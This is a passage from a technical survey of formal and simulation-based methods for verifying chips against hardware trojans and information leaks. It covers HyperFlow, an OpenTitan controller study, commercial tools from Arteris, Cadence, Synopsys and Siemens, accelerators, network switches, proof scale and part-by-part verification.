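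Changing the processor to pass the check takes longer. The check covers timing, and an ordinary multiplier finishes sooner for some numbers than for others, so HyperFlow's multiplier always takes as long as the slowest multiplication. When the processor switches to less secret work, it drains the pipeline, clears the branch predictor and invalidates the caches. The designers were surprised to find that a buffer of pending memory writes could also leak information by delaying later instructions. They made the processor empty this buffer before lowering the security level.

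On an FPGA, HyperFlow used 40,205 lookup tables, compared with 34,508 for the unmodified processor. Test programs took 12.4 per cent more cycles per instruction on average, and the worst case, a multiplication benchmark, took about 70 per cent more.

HyperFlow must also release some information deliberately, such as when one process sends a message to another. The source contains 38 expressions that lower a secrecy label, raise a trust label, or both. ChiselFlow's rules for these exceptions are meant to let only sufficiently trusted parties influence what the processor releases. However, the noninterference theorem covers only designs without such exceptions, and Ferraiuolo and colleagues leave a proof of the rules to future work. A dishonest supplier could use an exception to hide a trojan, but a buyer would have only 38 expressions and their conditions to review, much less than the whole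 source.

The theorem covers a core version of the language without arrays, records or modules. Ferraiuolo and colleagues say these features introduce no new difficulty. A buyer must also trust the solver Z3 and the checker, which makes up most of a 13,000-line program. This is far more code than the couple of pages Necula needed for the core of a proof checker.

HyperFlow is designed to protect against malicious software, not a malicious supplier. Its prototype has no accelerators and does not support memory-mapped input and output, through which a processor controls other devices. The memory controller is a fixed part of the FPGA, so the labels do not cover it.

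### OpenTitan: one controller in simulation

OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust, a small secure system that checks a computer's software at start-up and protects its keys. It combines an Ibex processor with encryption blocks, several memories and the controllers that guard them. In 2023, Meza, Restuccia and colleagues used information-flow tracking to examine its controller for one-time-programmable memory, which holds data for secure start-up and for proving the device's identity. The study, summarised in IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* (2025), used simulation, so it did not produce a proof.

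*Security verification of an open source hardware root of trust*, by Rizzo and Oberg, describes one of the rules, that no one should be able to read the constant `RndCnstKey` on the controller's outputs. The controller scrambles stored keys with this constant to protect them against physical attacks. In the tests, the constant left the controller only in scrambled form. Inside the controller, though, intermediate values of the constant appeared at the output of the scrambling block. Rizzo and Oberg considered the risk low, but OpenTitan changed the design.

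Functional tests could easily miss this kind of accidental leak, because the scrambling still gives the right result. The study is weaker evidence about trojans, because a trojan in the controller could wait for a command that none of the tests issue. The constant is also part of the netlist, so a supplier or contractor with a copy could read the constant without a trojan. A more useful rule against such an attacker would protect a secret that enters the chip after manufacture.

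Rizzo worked for OpenTitan and Oberg for the maker of the tool, so their article partly promotes both. Neither the article nor the IEEE summary gives the controller's size, the running time or the hours of labour. The other controllers and the connections between them would need their own rules.

### What commercial tools prove

The OpenTitan study used Radix, a tool from Cycuity, a company that grew out of the San Diego work on gate-level tracking. Arteris, which sells on-chip networks and related software, completed its purchase of Cycuity on 14 January 2026 (Arteris, 2026).

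Radix comes in three versions. Arteris' *Cycuity Radix-S* describes a version that adds a security model to the RTL and checks flow rules while a customer's existing tests run in an ordinary simulator. Arteris' *Cycuity Radix-M* describes a version for emulators, hardware that runs a design much faster than software can simulate it. Engineers can then apply the same rules to a complete system-on-chip while it runs its firmware. According to Arteris' *Cycuity Radix-ST*, the third version scans the source for known types of weakness without running tests and marks the lines responsible, as a first step before using the other two.

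The conference slides *Building a Comprehensive Hardware Security Methodology* explain that the Radix analysis treats the tracked data symbolically, so a result holds for every value of a secret key. The signals that allow or block a flow, however, take the concrete values that the tests give them. The analysis can therefore miss a rare trigger, as can any simulation with exact taint rules. Arteris advertises Radix-S as a way to "ensure the absence of security weaknesses", which simulation cannot do.

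Other companies sell tools that do attempt proofs. Cadence's *Jasper SPV App* describes a tool that takes RTL with a secure area, such as a key register, tries to prove that data there cannot leak or change illegally, and uses taint to display the path if the proof fails. Synopsys' *Leading Formal Innovations* describes a similar check in both directions. In Siemens' *Questa Verify Secure*, the engineer lists the protected storage and permitted access paths in a spreadsheet, and the tool searches for any other path.

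| Tool | Company | Method | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radix-S | Arteris | simulation | no forbidden flow in the tests |
| Radix-M | Arteris | emulation | no forbidden flow while the chosen software ran |
| Radix-ST | Arteris | source scan | the scan found no known type of weakness |
| Jasper SPV | Cadence | formal proof | no forbidden flow under the stated assumptions |
| VC Formal FSV | Synopsys | formal proof | no forbidden flow under the stated assumptions |
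| Questa Verify Secure | Siemens | formal proof | no access except by the listed paths |

The proof tools may also stop without an answer, or cover only a limited number of cycles. Cadence advertises that SPV scales to large designs, while the Radix slides list scalability as a weakness of formal methods. Both sources promote a product. Ganesan and Nuthakki cite an earlier study in which bounded model checking reached only about 30 clock cycles of a large multi-core system-on-chip in 24 hours. An engineer can do much better by checking one block at a time, or by letting the solver choose the starting state.

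### Accelerators

Cryptographic accelerators have some of the strongest results. The two-copy method proved that clean AES and RSA cores contain no sequential trojans. An encryption core has a public specification, its jobs are usually independent of one another, and an engineer can easily identify the secret inputs. Neural-network accelerators lack most of these advantages, and published trojan proofs have concentrated on ciphers. A-QED and G-QED have found errors in AI and other accelerators, but they look for functional errors over a limited number of cycles. The open-source neural-network accelerators NVDLA and Gemmini would be good test cases for a trojan proof because anyone could repeat it.

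The difficulty would depend heavily on the property. Suppose each cell of the 128 × 128 matrix unit described earlier has an 8-bit weight and a 32-bit running total. These registers hold

128 × 128 × (8 + 32) = 655,360 bits.

If the property is that the data does not affect when the unit finishes, all these bits belong to the data group in a one-cycle proof. The solver then compares only the counters and state machines that control the unit. It can ignore the multipliers because no control signal depends on their results. Such a proof might therefore be feasible even for a much larger grid.

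It would fail on a design that skips multiplications by zero to save time, since its running time then depends on the data. This is a real timing leak, though not a trojan. The buyer would have to disable the feature, accept the leak, or allow it as an exception, which an attacker could then use to signal through timing.

Proving that the results are correct is much harder. A trojan might change a few products when a particular pattern appears in the data, without leaking any secret or altering the timing. To rule this out, the buyer needs a functional specification of the arithmetic, including its rounding rules. The solver then has to analyse the multipliers, which it could ignore in the timing proof.

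An accelerator also depends on blocks outside the matrix unit, such as the controller that fetches data from memory. If two customers share the chip, a trojan in that controller could copy one customer's weights into the other's memory, and the proof about the matrix unit would still be valid.

### On-chip networks and switches

An on-chip network carries data between the blocks of a single chip. A switch chip forwards packets between computers on a network, and a network-interface chip connects a computer to that network. In all three, data from different parties shares the same wires and buffers.

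Early gate-level tracking covered small examples. Ferraiuolo and colleagues mention a study of isolation on I2C and USB, two standards for connecting devices, among the work that simulated only small components. *Network-on-Chip Firewall* (2014) deals with phone chips in which some blocks may be defective or malicious. It places a firewall on the on-chip network to control what those blocks can access, and analyses the firewall by model checking. The designers suggest also using information-flow methods to verify the components the system must trust. Such a firewall could limit the damage from an undetected trojan in another block, but only if that block cannot bypass the firewall.

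Timing makes noninterference difficult on a shared network. Suppose two customers, A and B, send packets through one output, and A has priority:

```
if (a_valid)      out <= a_packet;
else if (b_valid) out <= b_packet;
```

If A and B send packets through the router at the same time, B has to wait, so measurements of B's own delays can reveal when A is active. A miter with A's traffic as the source and B's delivery times as the observation fails within a cycle or two, even though the router contains no trojan.

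A fixed timetable solves this problem. A may use the output only in even cycles and B only in odd cycles, even if the other has nothing to send. SurfNoC, an on-chip network from 2013, arranges such time slots in waves, so a packet does not have to wait for a new slot at every router. Its designers evaluated it with gate-level information-flow analysis.

Fixed slots waste capacity when traffic is uneven. With eight customers and equal slots, the only active customer gets an eighth of the output's speed. A data-center switch is supposed to let busy users take the capacity that others leave unused, so full noninterference between customers normally does not hold, by design. A buyer would need a narrower property that a trojan-free switch can satisfy.

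One possible check is that a packet's payload, which the switch only has to pass on, does not affect the packet's destination, when it leaves or any other packet. The miter gives both copies of the switch the same headers and arrival times but different payloads. It would catch a trojan that copies a packet to another port when the payload contains a secret phrase. The engineer would have to make an exception for error checks, because a switch may drop a packet whose checksum does not match its contents. The proof would miss a trigger in the headers, which are supposed to affect where the packet goes.

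Many switches are programmable, often in P4, a language that describes how to read packet headers and what to do with each packet. A proof about a P4 program can show that it never forwards a packet from one customer's network to another's. That proof assumes that the chip executes the program correctly, but a trojan in the chip's packet buffer could send an extra copy of a packet regardless of the program. A proof about the chip would not rule out a malicious P4 program or a wrong entry in its forwarding table. An operator who wants to rule out both attacks needs both proofs, along with evidence that the compiler translates the program correctly.

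### The largest designs and a data-center chip

These results are in approximate order of size. Where a source gives the size of a miter, the figure here is for one copy of the design. The units differ in size, because a cell can be as large as an adder and a lookup table can replace several gates.

| Design | Size | Property | Evidence and computing time | Work by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| serial-port controller | 5,829 gates | listed don't-care values have no effect | solver proof, about 9 s | listing the don't-care cases |
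| Sodor processor | 25,500 gates | secret does not affect chosen output | solver proof, 5 s | choosing source and output |
| Rocket processor | 61,900 gates | secret does not affect chosen output | solver proof, 4 s | choosing source and output |
| HyperFlow processor | 40,205 lookup tables | no flow against the labels, apart from exceptions | type check, seconds | labelling ports and changing the design |
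| largest BOOM processor | 136,000 cells | register data does not affect instruction timing | simulation only | choosing source, output and tests |
| secure enclave | 600,000 gates | secret does not affect chosen output | solver proof, 1.9 s | choosing source and output |
| BOOM processor | over 500,000 register bits | data does not affect control outputs | one-cycle proofs, 5 s per pipeline | 24 inspections with FastPath, 185 without |

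Even simulation can be slow for a design the size of the largest BOOM listed. Fan and colleagues found that adding CellIFT's shadow logic increased the design's cell count to 5.81 times the original and made simulation 143.72 times slower. The one-cycle proofs on the other BOOM depend on the exclusions and assumptions described earlier.

The secure enclave has the most gates of the designs with a completed solver proof. If each gate takes four to six transistors, its 600,000 gates amount to about 2.4 to 3.6 million transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell AI accelerator, introduced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors, roughly 60,000 to 90,000 times as many as the enclave. Nvidia's Spectrum-4 switch chip has about 100 billion, roughly 30,000 to 40,000 times as many as the enclave.

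These ratios are a poor guide to how hard a proof would be. Many of a large chip's transistors are in memory. A standard on-chip memory cell uses six transistors per bit, so 100 megabytes take 4.8 billion transistors. A solver can often replace such a memory with a simple rule, for example that a read returns the last value written to the same address. Large chips also contain many copies of the same block. An engineer can prove a property of one multiplier cell and use it for all 16,384 cells in the grid above, after checking that the copies are identical. Other transistors belong to analog circuits, such as high-speed links, which the RTL does not describe.

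The enclave result does not mean that every design of up to 600,000 gates can be verified, since every version of the solver failed on the much smaller floating-point multiplier. More useful measures of difficulty are how much of the control logic the secret can affect, how many blocks interact, and whether the property depends on arithmetic.

The open literature contains no proof that a complete commercial chip is free of trojans or satisfies noninterference. Companies may have done unpublished work, but outsiders cannot assess it. HiPEAC, a European network for computing research, still recommends investing in tools for exhaustive security analysis of complete systems-on-chip.

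### Proving a chip in parts

A buyer could start with the blocks that would do the most harm if they contained a trojan:

| Part | Property | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| key storage | the key reaches only the cipher, and untrusted inputs cannot change it | what the cipher does with the key |
| debug port | while locked, the port cannot read or change protected registers | who can unlock the port |
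| firmware loading | the processor runs new code only after a successful signature check | whether the signed code is safe |
| memory isolation | each block can access only the memory assigned to it | what a block does with its own memory |

Key storage is a practical place to begin because the secret has a known location. In an example from Cadence slides (2022), the key stays inside the control unit of a key manager. The engineer checks that taint from the key cannot reach the unit's outputs and, separately, that taint from the inputs cannot reach the key. If the unit has to send the key to a cipher, that output needs an exception, and the cipher needs its own functional proof.

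For a debug port, the engineer can assume that the lock is on and prove that no information flows through the port in either direction. A separate proof must show that only the approved procedure can open the lock. Otherwise a trojan could open it, and the first proof would no longer apply. Synopsys' *Techniques for Ensuring Security in Processor-based SoCs* applies Radix-S to the debug lock of the company's ARC processors. That check runs in simulation, so it could miss an unusual sequence of commands that opens the lock.

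Firmware loading has a similar gap. The chip checks a digital signature on the code, then lets the processor run it. A trojan in another block could change the code in memory after the check succeeds but before the processor reads it. The engineer therefore also has to prove that nothing can write to that memory after the check begins. Proving that the signature circuit does its arithmetic correctly is a separate and probably harder task.

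A firewall on the on-chip network can isolate memory, as can labels on memory pages, which HyperFlow uses. This isolation limits where a trojan in another block can read and write data, which may be enough to protect a key. It does not stop the trojan from producing wrong results, wasting power or sending information by varying how often it uses a shared bus.

Each proof also relies on assumptions about neighbouring blocks. The proof for the key store might rely on the cipher never requesting a key during reset, while the proof for the cipher relies on the key store never sending one then. If each assumption is justified only by the other, the argument is circular. It is sound if the proof for each block relies on the other block's correct behaviour only in earlier cycles, because both assumptions hold at the start and each later cycle follows by induction.

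The wiring between the blocks and the circuits that distribute clocks, resets and power also need proofs. Test circuitry that a contractor adds later may connect to registers in every block, so the engineer would have to repeat the proofs on the new netlist. In *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures*, Tan, Fisseha and colleagues (2023) stress that verification has to cover every trusted component, in both hardware and software. They studied designs that need fewer trusted components because only a small hardware enclave handles unencrypted data. A trojan elsewhere on the chip can then read only ciphertext, although it can still corrupt or delay the work. This is less helpful for a neural-network accelerator, because the enclave would have to contain the matrix units, which do most of the chip's arithmetic.
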